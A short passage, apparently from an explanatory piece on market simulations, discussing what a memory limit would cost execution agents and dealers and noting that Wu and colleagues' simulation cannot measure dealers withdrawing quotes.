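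The loss from a memory limit would depend on the market. In the execution game, a lone seller does best by selling evenly, which requires only a clock and a count of its remaining shares. A real execution agent may need recent prices to judge how much the market can absorb, and without them it could sell too quickly when buyers are scarce.

Dealers can also respond to a constraint by quoting less often or not at all, which would leave customers with nobody to trade with at short notice. Wu and colleagues' simulation can't measure this loss, because all ten dealers must quote at every step and customers trade the same amount whatever it costs.
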